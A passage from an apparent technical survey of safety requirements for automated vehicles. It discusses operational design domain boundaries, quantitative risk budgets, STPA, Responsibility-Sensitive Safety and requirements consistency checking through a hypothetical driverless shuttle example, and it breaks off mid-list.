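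Handing control to a person is often no better. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 s to stabilise a car's steering after taking over, during which a car at 100 km/h travels almost 1 km. The shuttle has no driver to take over, and the San Francisco power cut showed the risk of relying on remote help when many vehicles need it at once.

A requirement to stop gives the shuttle a response in every situation, which satisfies internal completeness. Environment completeness also requires the response to be acceptable, and developers cannot check this for situations they have not imagined. They can still make an acceptable response more likely by considering where the shuttle might stop instead of why. On a single mapped route, they can list the places where stopping is dangerous and forbid the shuttle to enter a railway crossing unless the road beyond it is clear.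 The shuttle would then be less likely to stop on the tracks, whatever the reason for stopping.

### Recognising the boundary

Any requirement for conditions outside the ODD depends on the system detecting that it has left. ISO 34503 does not cover requirements for monitoring ODD attributes, so developers have to write these themselves. Hawkins and colleagues argue that systems will never recognize the boundary perfectly. In one of their examples, a farm robot can work in rain but not in snow. As the temperature falls, the rain turns to sleet and then to snow, and the robot cannot determine when it left its ODD.

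Sometimes the system has to rely on an indirect measurement. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car whose ODD has a limit on rainfall and whose only rain sensor controls the windscreen wipers. The car treats the switch to fast wiping as the boundary. This is acceptable because the wipers switch before the rain reaches the limit. Developers can build in a similar margin for other attributes. A drone that can fly in winds below 15 km/h, with gusts of up to 20 km/h, might use a single limit of 12 km/h. Such margins allow for slow or inaccurate sensors, but they make the usable ODD smaller.

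Conditions can also fluctuate around a boundary. Fast-moving clouds could take the light above and below 11 lux every few seconds, making the York robot repeatedly slow down and speed up. The usual remedy is to make the ODD easier to leave than to re-enter, for example by slowing the robot at 11 lux and speeding it up only once the light has stayed above 15 lux for a minute.

Other organisations can also change the conditions. MISRA notes that no single organisation is responsible for ensuring that all parts of the road transport system work together safely. A city might fit dimmer street lamps without telling the shuttle's operator, and a stretch of road that used to be inside the ODD at night would then fall outside it.

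Margins help only with attributes that the system measures. A score like the one Christensen and colleagues propose falls as conditions move away from the recorded data, so it could warn of unusual combinations, but it too covers only recorded attributes. The software can also mistake an unlisted situation for a listed one. Developers define the class for everything else by what is actually present, but the shuttle acts on its detector's output. When the detector classifies the person in the carnival costume as a bush, the shuttle registers nothing unusual and applies the requirements for bushes.

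## Arguing completeness from harms and general rules instead of situations

A person can end up in front of the shuttle in countless ways, but there are far fewer kinds of outcome. The shuttle hits the person at some speed or misses, and the person is unhurt, injured or killed. A safety goal that limits these outcomes doesn't require a list of postures, costumes or weather, and it still applies when the detector misclassifies a person as a bush. Developers can also start from the commands the driving software can give, or from driving rules meant for every road. With any of these approaches, they don't have to list every situation, but they do have to defend other claims.

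### A budget for each kind of injury

Warg and colleagues proposed the Quantitative Risk Norm as a replacement for the usual hazard analysis. Developers first choose consequence classes, such as light injury, severe injury and death, and give each class a maximum frequency per hour of operation. They can add classes for unwelcome events that injure no one, such as dented bodywork or a pedestrian having to jump clear.

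They then sort every conceivable incident into incident types. Most types combine what the vehicle hits with a range of impact speeds, for example "collision with a pedestrian or cyclist at up to 10 km/h". Others cover incidents that the vehicle causes without colliding with anything, as when a cyclist swerves away from the shuttle and into a parked car. Every incident must belong to exactly one type, so that the developers neither count it twice nor leave it out of the argument. Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren point out in *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* that a type for all "other" losses covers any incident that would otherwise be left out.

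Each type k gets a maximum frequency fₖ, and this limit becomes a safety goal. The developers also estimate pⱼₖ, the share of type k incidents that lead to consequence class j. If Fⱼ is the budget for class j, the norm requires, for every class,

pⱼ₁f₁ + pⱼ₂f₂ + … + pⱼₙfₙ < Fⱼ

In an invented example, the shuttle can have two types of collision with pedestrians, slow and fast. Of the slow collisions, 70% cause light injuries and 30% severe ones. Of the fast collisions, 20% cause light injuries, 50% severe injuries and 30% deaths. The table gives frequencies per hour.

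| | Limit for the type | Light injury | Severe injury | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow collisions** | 10⁻⁶ | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 |
| **Fast collisions** | 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| **Total** | | 7.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| **Budget** | | 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ |

Light and severe injuries stay within their budgets, but deaths are three times as frequent as their budget allows. Since 30% of fast collisions are fatal, the limit on fast collisions would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one in 30 million hours, unless the developers made these collisions less deadly. If a lower speed reduced the share of deaths to 9%, the original limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour would be low enough, even if everyone who would have died were severely injured instead.

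Warg and colleagues give two tests for where to divide types. Developers must be able to estimate how much each type contributes to each consequence class, and the vehicle's designers must be able to use the distinction. A boundary at 10 km/h makes sense if severe injuries become much more likely above that speed, but separating 17 km/h from 19 km/h is probably too fine. A separate type for pedestrians with haemophilia would be useless because no camera can recognise them.

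The resulting safety goals are complete in the risk sense. They permit a stated amount of harm, so a real vehicle can meet them, unlike the goal "the shuttle shall cause no harm". They also refer to collisions at a given speed, which can be counted.

Warg and colleagues expect some readers to object to a document that permits a certain number of deaths. They reply that existing standards also accept some deaths but leave the number implicit, which can hide mistakes. Under ISO 26262, for example, a part normally inherits the integrity level of the safety goal it serves. Thousands of software elements could therefore each have level A under a single level A goal, even though each adds a way to violate it. A numerical budget makes the problem obvious, because 1,000 elements that may each fail dangerously once in 10⁸ hours may together cause a failure every 10⁵ hours. Such a budget also covers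 broken parts, design errors and sensor limits together, whereas existing standards divide them between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

### Showing that a vehicle meets the budget

The developers of a shuttle with defective brakes could write the same safety goals as the developers of a good one. A classification that is complete by definition provides no evidence about the vehicle, so the hard part is showing that the frequency of each class of harm stays below its limit. Showing this for deaths would take far more driving than any developer can do before launch.

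Warg and colleagues accept that much of the complexity remains, but they place it in the design work, where engineers analyse situations to meet the safety goals rather than to define them. This is an improvement. If the shuttle's engineers forget that people can lie in the road, they will underestimate the collision rate, but hitting such a person still violates a safety goal and counts against the budget. With a traditional hazard list, the same oversight could have left the case out of the requirements.

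Gyllenhammar and colleagues divide the claim that an automated vehicle is acceptably safe into 20 goals and list open research gaps for 11 of them. They list none for the goal that the norm covers all relevant losses. Most of the gaps concern whether the vehicle can reliably assess its surroundings and its own abilities, and whether engineers can predict the probability of every kind of loss.

Engineers also have to consider situations again when they calculate a frequency. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) applies the risk norm to pedestrians, using Swedish injury data to set the acceptable time between accidents. It then divides driving by road type, because a car meets pedestrians more often in a city than on a highway. Suppose the norm allows one accident of a given severity in 10 million hours. If someone steps in front of the car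 once every 100 hours, the car may hit at most one in 100,000 of these people. If this happens once every 10,000 hours, the limit is one in 1,000.

These calculations need exposure figures, which depend on how the vehicle drives. Warg and colleagues criticized the hazard analysis in ISO 26262 for the same dependence. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) also finds it in an ISO 21448 example that turns a risk limit into a test target, and adds that the example uses conditional probabilities incorrectly. Such an error does less damage under the risk norm, where it affects the evidence but not the safety goals.

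The severity shares can be wrong too. Suppose the shuttle stops after a collision, then moves off again and drags the person underneath it. The person was already in contact with the shuttle, so this second injury has no impact speed. The developers might count it as a slow collision or put it under "other", and the classification would be complete either way. But if they estimated the 70/30 split from people bumped by vehicles at walking pace, they would badly underestimate the harm from dragging. An "other" type is even harder to assess, because nobody knows which injuries belong in it.

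Forecasts that treat vehicle failures as independent also go wrong when many vehicles fail together. Koopman and Widen (2024) warn in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that a faulty update, an overloaded mobile network or a large power cut could affect hundreds of cars at once. A power cut in San Francisco in 2025 closely matched their description, although it mostly caused blocked roads.

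*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) keeps a list of hazardous scenarios but compares the risk of each with the total acceptable risk. If a scenario accounts for only a small fraction of that total, developers may accept it. Otherwise they change the product to make the scenario rarer or less harmful, or add a safety measure with its own numerical requirement. Engineers can connect such numbers to particular brakes and sensors more easily than they can a fleet-wide death rate, but the total risk they calculate includes only the scenarios that someone has listed.

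*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes 12 criteria that Waymo uses to decide whether new software may go into service. One compares predicted collision rates, separated by severity, with a benchmark for human drivers. Others cover traffic rules, cybersecurity, inappropriate stops and requirements that the software has not yet met. Favarò and colleagues consider it impossible at present to add up all the risks from such different sources numerically, so senior staff weigh the results by judgement. Outsiders cannot check how strict the criteria are because the paper omits the target values.

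A vehicle can also use the norm while it drives. In *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*, by Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, the vehicle estimates how likely each kind of loss is under current conditions and adjusts its driving until the estimates fit the norm. In their example, a pedestrian may step into the road while another car follows close behind. Hard braking protects the pedestrian but risks a rear-end collision. When nobody is following, the vehicle can plan to brake harder and may therefore drive faster. *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems*, by Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues (2026), generalises the method and finds in simulation that setting limits for several levels of injury is safer. The results depend on statistical models of when people step into the road, so a vehicle with a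 poor model could exceed the norm even when its own calculations show that it complies.

### Who bears the permitted risk

The inequality limits the number of deaths but not who dies. Suppose a tenth of the people near the shuttle's route are children. A proportional split of the death budget would be 10⁻⁹ per hour for children and 9 × 10⁻⁹ for adults, but the inequality would still hold if every permitted death were a child's. This could happen unintentionally if small people are harder to detect. Warg and colleagues raise this case and say that such an allocation would hardly be acceptable, even if the total were low compared with human driving.

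Koopman and Widen make the same point about comparisons with human drivers. They imagine automated vehicles that halve road deaths, but every person killed is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also quote an example in which vehicles save 1,000 car occupants but kill 100 more pedestrians. They conclude that a lower death toll is necessary but not sufficient, and that developers should also avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable groups. A European Commission report they cite goes further, recommending that no category of road user should face a higher risk than before.

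Developers can add separate limits for children, cyclists or road workers, and Favarò and colleagues describe a separate assessment of vulnerable road users at Waymo. But developers then need a list of groups, and they may leave one out. Wheelchair users, for example, might bear an unfair share of the risk because nobody set a limit for them. Smaller groups also have smaller limits, which are harder to check because showing a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about ten times as much driving as showing one below 10⁻⁸. A single budget is simple to complete because it needs no list of groups, but it may be unfair, and making it fairer brings back part of the listing.

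### From losses to unsafe commands

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Leveson and colleagues, also starts from unacceptable losses. It produces constraints on what the system's controllers may do, without requiring frequencies. *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4*, by Yang, Di and colleagues, describes its four steps. Analysts first define the purpose of the analysis, including the losses to prevent. They then model the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. Next, they look for unsafe control actions, meaning commands that could lead to a loss. Finally, they work out how each unsafe action could come about.

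A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to give a necessary command, give a command that is dangerous in the circumstances, give a command at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or apply a command for too long or not long enough. The table applies this to one command, "hold the brakes", after the shuttle has hit a pedestrian. The loss to prevent is death or injury.

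| Kind of unsafe control action | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| **Not given** | The software does not hold the brakes on a slope, and the shuttle rolls over the person | Hold the brakes after every collision |
| **Given when dangerous** | The software holds the brakes on a railway crossing as a train approaches | Do not remain on a crossing |
| **Wrong time or order** | The software starts to pull over and only then holds the brakes | Hold the brakes before any other manoeuvre |
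| **Wrong duration** | The software releases the brakes while the person is underneath | Do not release the brakes while anyone is under the shuttle |

The last constraint is essentially R4, the requirement that the shuttle's developers originally missed. The analysts then ask why the software might release the brakes too soon. One possible reason is that it has no information about the space under the floor and assumes nobody is there because it hasn't detected anyone. The analysts therefore add a requirement for an underbody sensor or a check by a human operator. The table also contains the earlier conflict between R4 and clearing a railway crossing, and the developers would have to decide which constraint takes priority.

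For any single command, the four kinds cover the ways in which giving, withholding, timing or ending it can be wrong, so analysts can check that they have considered every command in the control structure under all four. They have no such check for the circumstances that make a command dangerous, and someone still had to think of a person underneath the shuttle. But "When would it be dangerous to release the brakes?" is a much narrower question than "What could go wrong?", so an analyst is more likely to answer it well.

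The method also depends on drawing the control structure broadly enough. If it includes Waymo's remote staff as controllers, an analyst working through the heading for wrong timing will consider a confirmation that arrives too late, and will next ask what could delay it. The analyst might then think of a power cut that makes every car request confirmation at once. If the control structure covered only the car, the analyst would have no reason to ask what could delay a confirmation.

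Yang and colleagues applied STPA to a highway pilot, which drives a car on motorways while a person remains ready to take over. They separated strategic decisions about the trip, tactical decisions about manoeuvres, and operational control of steering and speed. They identified 13 system-level hazards and 24 control flows. They argue that completeness is no longer theoretically impossible if the analysis treats scenarios as results of the interaction between vehicle and environment instead of as inputs.

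Their evidence for this is thin. They count control flows only for the strategic and operational controllers, although they call the tactical controller the most critical for safety. They also leave their detailed model of the driving environment to a later paper. Some entries in their partial list are very broad. One is failing to give a steering or speed command in "unplanned situations", which could be almost anything, so a tester wouldn't know which ones to try. They may have listed every command without listing every reason a command could go wrong.

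### A rule for keeping a safe distance

A more ambitious idea is to write driving rules that guarantee safety whatever the traffic does. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) while working at Mobileye, a supplier of driving technology. They objected that developers who test against a list of scenarios may tune the car to pass those without making it safe in others. Their goal is that an automated car should never cause an accident and should be able to make up for reasonable mistakes by others. They rejected the goal of never being in an accident because a car with vehicles on every side cannot escape if one swerves into it.

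*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) lists the five informal principles on which RSS rests. A car should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way, and it should take care where visibility is poor. It should also avoid any crash that it can avoid without causing another. Engineers turn these principles into rules, each with a condition that the car can check immediately and a proper response that the car must carry out to stay safe. The condition must guarantee that if the car starts the proper response now, it will not collide later.

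For two cars in the same lane, the proper response is to brake at a comfortable rate after a short reaction time. The condition is that the gap between the cars exceeds

d = max(0, vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B)

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's reaction time, a is its greatest acceleration during that time, b is its comfortable braking rate, and B is the hardest braking expected of the front car. The first two terms inside the bracket give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The next term is its braking distance, and the last term subtracts the front car's braking distance.

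Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 12.5 + 0.25 m before braking and 84.5 m while braking, and the front car needs 39.1 m to stop. The required gap is therefore about 58 m.

Hasuo gives a short proof that this condition is enough. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates as hard as it can throughout its reaction time while the front car brakes as hard as it can. Since the front car can brake harder than the rear car's comfortable rate, the gap is smallest either at the start or when the rear car has stopped. The condition keeps the gap above zero at both moments, so the cars never touch. The proof covers every way the front car might slow down within the assumed limit, which no set of test scenarios could do.

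RSS would also let the shuttle follow the cyclist ahead at a safe distance, whereas R1, taken literally, required it to stop. The required gap is about 9.9 m if both travel at 25 km/h, the shuttle can accelerate at no more than 1 m/s² and brakes within R2's limit, and the cyclist brakes at up to 5 m/s².

The mathematical basis of RSS has become firmer since 2017. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) criticised the original proposal for expressing its rules in equations of motion without a formal logic, so that nobody could derive their logical consequences. In *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), researchers used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that no collisions occur under the part of RSS that concerns distance along the lane. They also turned the verified model into code to test in simulation.

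However, the rules are less general than the principles. Hasuo explains that engineers design each rule for one driving scenario, such as following in a lane, cutting in or crossing a junction, and that the proof depends heavily on the scenario. Each rule covers infinitely many speeds and distances, but someone still has to list the scenarios and argue that the list is complete. The five principles do not cover every duty either. None of them covers what to do after a collision, so the shuttle's developers could follow all five and still miss R4.

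### What other road users may be expected to do

The proof holds only while the front car brakes no harder than B. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly, its braking distance is close to zero and the rear car needs a gap of about 97 m instead of 58 m. The shuttle has the same problem if the cyclist ahead falls and stops at once, which raises the required gap from 9.9 m to 14.7 m. Assumptions about the vehicle itself matter as much. If worn brakes reduce the rear car's braking from 4 to 3 m/s², it needs a gap of about 86 m.

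These limits are domain assumptions, and RSS makes them explicit. Developers could choose more cautious values, but long gaps slow traffic and encourage other drivers to cut in. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a policy assertive enough to be useful, and left regulators and companies to agree on the values. In their safety argument, Gyllenhammar and colleagues describe this dilemma for formal methods in general, since worst-case assumptions make a vehicle perform poorly, while assuming that other people follow the rules can make it unsafe.

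IEEE 2846, a standard from 2022, defines a minimum set of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users that developers must consider when they build safety models such as RSS. Examples include how hard a vehicle ahead may brake and how fast a vehicle alongside may move sideways. The standard does not fix the numerical limits, so two companies can consider the same assumptions and choose different values.

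A common list makes it harder to forget an assumption, and reviewers can ask each company to defend its numbers. But because the list is a minimum, meeting it does not show that a model's assumptions are complete. Deciding what is "reasonably foreseeable" also requires judgement, and developers can judge badly, as Uber did about pedestrians away from crossings and Cruise did about a pedestrian hit by another car.

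Hasuo explains that, according to supporters of RSS, a car that followed the RSS principles is not responsible for an accident, even when an assumption fails. This could help courts and manufacturers, but blame can still be difficult to settle. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) shows that when the model includes reaction delays, the moment that decides responsibility can differ between the two cars, and it is not obvious that every accident has such a moment.

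Being blameless is also a weaker property than being safe. Warg and colleagues criticise RSS for leaving out how often accidents happen and how severe they are. A shuttle that obeyed every rule but often hit people who stepped out too late might be blameless under RSS and far over its budget for severe injuries. They suggest using such rules as part of the design, provided that the resulting vehicle meets safety goals like those from the risk norm. This seems better, because the driving software can check the rules many times a second, and comparing the vehicle's injury rate with the budget shows whether the assumptions behind the rules were good enough.

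### When the vehicle measures the gap wrongly

The following-distance rule refers to the true gap, but the car acts on an estimate from its sensors. If the true gap is 55 m and the software measures 60 m, the rule appears to be met when it is not. A margin of 5 m would cover this error, but no margin helps if the software fails to detect the car ahead.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat errors in sensing separately from errors in planning. Their target is one fatality in 10⁹ hours of driving. They propose using at least two independent subsystems to detect each object, and calculate that about 10⁵ hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate the sensing. Fewer hours are needed because the small probabilities of independent errors multiply. If a camera system and a radar system each independently miss one object in 10,000, both miss the same object only once in 100 million.

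Independence is a strong assumption in an open context. Heavy rain can affect both systems, and so can an oversight shared by their developers. If neither team thought of people lying in the road, both systems could miss the same person.

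## What it means for safety requirements to be consistent

Requirements that make sense individually can still conflict. R1 requires the shuttle to stop before reaching anyone in its path, and R2 requires it to brake no harder than 2.5 m/s². If someone steps out close ahead, the shuttle cannot satisfy both.

*Consistency Checking of Functional Requirements* (Vuotto, 2018) defines requirements as consistent if someone could build a system that meets them all. Many checks test only a weaker property, that at least one possible course of events satisfies all the requirements together. If none exists, nobody can build the system. But finding one favourable course of events does not show that a system could meet the requirements in other circumstances, so researchers have defined stricter notions of consistency.

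### Requirements that hold because nothing happens

The weakest notion of consistency is satisfiability, which requires only that at least one course of events violates none of the requirements. Many safety requirements have the form "if X happens, do Y", and such a requirement holds vacuously if X never happens. In Vuotto's example, the rule that every message is eventually received holds in a system where nobody sends any messages. R1 holds on any day when the shuttle's path stays empty, even if the shuttle would have reacted badly to a person.

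Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, give an example with a care robot. One rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request if the user is dressed. Another forbids it to open them for 40 minutes after any request. Once a dressed user asks, the robot will have to break one of the rules. They are still satisfiable, because both hold if nobody ever asks. Feng and colleagues call this a vacuous conflict.

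*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) cites an earlier finding that about a fifth of specifications hold vacuously when engineers first check a new hardware design, and that a vacuous result always points to a real problem. The figure may not apply to vehicles or robots.

Existential consistency excludes such cases by requiring a course of events in which X happens at least once and the system responds as it should. For a set of requirements, Becker also wants them to apply at the same moment where possible, since otherwise a course of events could satisfy them one after another. Becker checked nine motorway traffic rules this way and found that a rule to stay in the right-hand lane made the rules about changing lanes inapplicable. A car that never left that lane would have satisfied all nine, so a plain satisfiability check would have found nothing wrong.

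### Deadlines that collide

Some requirements conflict only after a particular sequence of events. *Incremental methods for checking real-time consistency* (Jéron, Markey and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that must answer every request after 3 to 4 time units. If it receives a repair signal, it must also go silent 5 units later and stay silent for 3 units. Suppose the repair signal arrives at time 0 and a request at time 3. The answer is due at time 6 or 7, but the system must stay silent from 5 to 8. From time 3, the system cannot avoid violating a requirement, even though it has not violated one yet.

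Post, Hoenicke and Podelski's *rt-Inconsistency* introduced the term "real-time inconsistency" for such traps. In Jéron and colleagues' version of the definition, a set of requirements is real-time consistent if every course of events that has not yet violated a requirement can continue forever without violating one.

They remove the conflict by adding a rule that no request may arrive during the 5 units after a repair signal. This works because a request at time 3 now counts as a violation as soon as it arrives. Under plain satisfiability, adding a requirement can never resolve a conflict, because it only rules out more courses of events. But the system does not control when people send requests, so the new rule is a domain assumption, and the conflict returns if someone sends a request anyway.

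### Requirements that no system can meet

*Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (Backes, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) illustrates realizability with a component that receives a whole number and must output exactly half of it as a whole number. This requirement is consistent, because an input of 2 and an output of 1 satisfy it, but it is not realizable, because no whole number is half of 3. Assuming that all inputs are even would make it realizable.

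A consistency check can pick a convenient input, whereas a real component has to cope with every input that its assumptions allow. Gacek, Katis and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories*, express this with the idea of a viable state, one from which the system can keep meeting its requirements forever:

Viable(s) = for every input i with A(s, i), there is a next state s′ with G(s, i, s′) and Viable(s′)

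Here A(s, i) means that the assumptions allow input i in state s, and G(s, i, s′) means that the requirements permit the system to move to s′ in response. The requirements are realizable if they permit the system to start in at least one viable state.

Jéron and colleagues place real-time consistency between existential consistency and notions such as realizability, in which the system and its environment are opponents in a game. The order is only approximate, because a realizable set can still contain traps, provided that the system can avoid them.

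Gacek and colleagues gave a graduate class an exercise that shows why the difference matters. Six teams wrote requirements for the two software components of a microwave oven, then used them to prove three safety requirements for the whole oven. All six produced proofs, but only one team had written component requirements that anyone could implement. One team required the remaining time to fall during cooking, and also to stay unchanged while the keypad was enabled and nobody pressed a button. An oven cannot do both if its keypad is enabled during cooking and nobody presses a button. A consistency check missed this conflict because it only required that the requirements could all be met in at least one case. The team's proof had the same flaw as a proof of K, S ⊢ R from contradictory statements.

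### Two failures in a flight-control system

Experienced engineers make such mistakes too. Backes and colleagues studied the requirements for a NASA flight-control system with four redundant computers. Each computer multiplies its commands to the aircraft's control surfaces by a factor called the gain. The gain is 1 if all four computers are working and rises to 4 if only one is left. Two other requirements cover failures:

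- If a command has permanently failed, the computer shall set it to 0.
- If the computer's data link has failed, it shall set the gain to 1.

The engineers expressed the zero command as a gain of 0, so if both failures occur together, the gain must be 0 and 1 at once. The people who wrote the requirements and the engineers who translated them into logic had all missed this conflict. Realizability analysis revealed it and produced the combination of failures as a counterexample. After talking to the people who wrote the requirements, Backes and colleagues settled on an order of precedence. A failed command gives a gain of 0, a failed link alone gives a gain of 1, and the usual formula applies only if neither has failed.

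Gacek and colleagues report a related conflict in the same component, which had only 17 written requirements. The data link can send a message that the component is faulty, and the gain must then be 0. If the link has failed but still sends this message, the gain must again be both 0 and 1. They would add an assumption that a failed link never sends the message. But a failed link might send anything, so an order of precedence seems safer here as well, because the computer would still have a defined response.

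Translating requirements into logic can introduce conflicts. Gacek and colleagues also analysed an infusion pump whose drug flow must be zero in two of its modes. The written requirements limited the flow during a serious alarm to at most a low rate that keeps the vein open, which allows zero flow. The formal version required exactly that rate, which contradicted the zero flow.

Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, analysed 117 formal requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed. Many of the failures they found concerned the first moment of operation, because nobody had stated what could be true when the robot started. They also found a conflict between two requirements. The robot must immediately confirm an ambiguous or risky command, but if background noise is overpowering, it must use more than one form of input before confirming. If a command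 is ambiguous and the room is too noisy, the robot has no time to use a second form of input before it must confirm. They propose dropping the immediate confirmation, but do not report whether this resolved the conflict. They also checked each category of requirements separately, so a safety requirement could still conflict with a communication requirement. Some of their checks ran out of time.

### The shuttle's braking conflict

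R1 and R2 do not conflict by themselves, because a shuttle that never moved would satisfy both. They conflict because the developers also want it to travel at 25 km/h. A vehicle with speed v, reaction time ρ and braking rate b stops in a distance of

d = vρ + v² / 2b

At 25 km/h, the shuttle needs about 13.1 m to stop within R2's braking limit, including the 3.5 m it covers during its 0.5 s reaction time. Braking at 6 m/s² would shorten the total to about 7.5 m.

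Suppose someone steps out 8 m ahead of the shuttle. When the brakes come on, 4.5 m are left, and stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of at least 5.3 m/s², more than twice what R2 allows. If the shuttle keeps to R2, it hits the person at about 18 km/h. On most days nobody steps out so close and the shuttle meets both requirements, so the result of a consistency check depends on which definition of consistency the developers use.

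| Notion | Do R1 and R2 pass at 25 km/h if people may appear 8 m ahead? |
|---|---|
| **Satisfiability** | Yes, because the path may stay empty |
| **Existential consistency** | Yes, because someone may step out 30 m ahead, leaving room for a gentle stop |
| **Real-time consistency** | No, because when someone steps out 8 m ahead, nothing is violated yet but a violation is unavoidable |
| **Realizability** | No, because the shuttle cannot choose where people step out |

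Requirements researchers call such goals divergent, and they call the circumstances in which the goals conflict a boundary condition. In *ACoRe*'s (2023) example, the boundary condition is a high water level with methane present, because one goal then requires a pump to run and another requires it to stay off. For the shuttle, it is a person appearing less than 13.1 m ahead. *How to Identify Boundary Conditions with Contrasty Metric?* (2021) describes resolving a divergence by changing the goals or the domain properties until the boundary condition no longer occurs. The shuttle's developers can repair the conflict in three ways.

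The developers can lower the speed. Solving 0.5v + v²/5 = 8 gives v = 5.2 m/s, so the shuttle can meet both requirements if it travels at no more than about 18.7 km/h wherever people may appear 8 m ahead. This adds about 48 s to every kilometre driven at the lower speed. The limit protects only people who appear at least 8 m away. It would have to be 14 km/h for people 5 m away and less than 8 km/h for people 2 m away, so the developers have to assume some minimum distance even if they lower the speed.

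The developers can add a domain assumption that nobody enters the path less than 13.1 m ahead of the shuttle. The shuttle could then keep both its speed and its gentle braking, but someone would have to make the assumption true by putting up fences and banning parking near crossings. If the developers only write the assumption down, pedestrians may still step out closer than that, and the shuttle could hit them.

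They can also give R1 precedence over R2, allowing the shuttle to brake at 6 m/s² when a person is in its path. It would then stop half a metre short of the person, but passengers might fall. In February 2020, a passenger slipped to the floor when a driverless shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, stopped suddenly from 7.1 mph (11 km/h). Smart Columbus (2020), the programme behind the service, traced the stop to a slight steering deviation and said its planned changes would not entirely prevent sudden stops. The manufacturer, EasyMile, called the stop "the safest response", according to Smart Cities Dive (2020). Insurance Journal (2020) reports that the US regulator suspended passenger service on 16 EasyMile shuttles in 10 states. If R1 takes precedence, any false detection of a person could cause a similar fall.

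Lowering the speed and giving R1 precedence works better than doing either alone. At 18.7 km/h, the shuttle could stop in about 4.9 m by braking at 6 m/s², and it would need to brake that hard only for people who appeared less than 8 m ahead.

### Conflicts that assumptions hide

Finding the conflict between R1 and R2 requires domain knowledge, because nothing in their wording connects braking with distance. The conflict appears only once K includes the reaction time, the laws of motion and the possibility of a person 8 m ahead. *Formalization and Validation of Safety-Critical Requirements* (Cimatti, Roveri and colleagues, 2010), a study of European railway specifications, states that checking for logical contradictions requires no domain knowledge, which is true of a gain that must be both 0 and 1.

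If K contains too little, impossible behaviour can make requirements look consistent. The fault Becker saw most often was a sequence of traffic situations that vehicles could follow only by teleporting. A check whose world model allowed teleporting would have accepted these sequences.

An assumption that is too strong can also hide a conflict. If K includes the assumption that nobody appears less than 13.1 m ahead, R1 and R2 pass every check in the table, including realizability, even though the shuttle and the street are unchanged. If a child then runs out 8 m ahead, the software has no rule for choosing which requirement to break. In the extreme case, the assumptions contradict each other and allow no inputs. Every state is then viable under Gacek and colleagues' definition, because there is no input the system could fail to handle.

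Developers can look for hidden conflicts by removing one assumption at a time and repeating the check. If R1 and R2 conflict without the assumption about pedestrians, the developers need evidence for that assumption and a rule for what the shuttle should do when it is false.

### Contradictory rules and competing aims

Requirements can conflict logically even when people agree on the goal. Everyone involved in the flight-control system wanted a controllable aircraft, yet the requirements contradicted each other. People can also disagree about requirements that are consistent. If the developers limited the shuttle's braking to 4 m/s² and limited its speed accordingly, passengers could still find the braking limit too harsh and pedestrians could find it too gentle.

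Competing aims often become logical conflicts once people write them as rules. Feng and colleagues describe a patient with claustrophobia who wants the curtains open while a robot helps with dressing, which conflicts with a rule protecting the patient's privacy. In nine case studies, teams that included lawyers, ethicists and engineers checked 233 such rules and found 62 problems, including conflicts and redundant rules. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a system tracking a patient's vital signs outdoors when the patient's consent changes to forbid the tracking. Stopping would defeat the monitoring goal, so the controller cannot satisfy both requirements. Software can identify the two rules, but people have to decide whether consent or monitoring comes first.

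Rules can also be consistent but too restrictive. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), which presents a tool for checking such rules, calls a set overly restrictive if following every rule makes some desirable behavior impossible. In Feng and colleagues' example, a robot must call for support within 10 minutes of a user's fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. The robot can follow both rules, but it must then leave within 25 minutes of the fall, and the people responsible for the user want it to stay for at least 30. Comparing the two rules would not reveal this problem, so someone also has to write down the desired 30-minute stay and check whether the rules allow it.

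## Checking consistency and resolving conflicts without listing every situation

A reviewer who compares requirements two at a time will miss conflicts that involve three. Suppose the shuttle's developers add these requirements for narrow streets:

- R5: the shuttle shall keep at least 1 m away from parked vehicles when passing them, because their doors may open.
- R6: the shuttle shall not cross a solid line.
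- R7: the shuttle shall not wait behind a stationary obstacle for more than 60 s.

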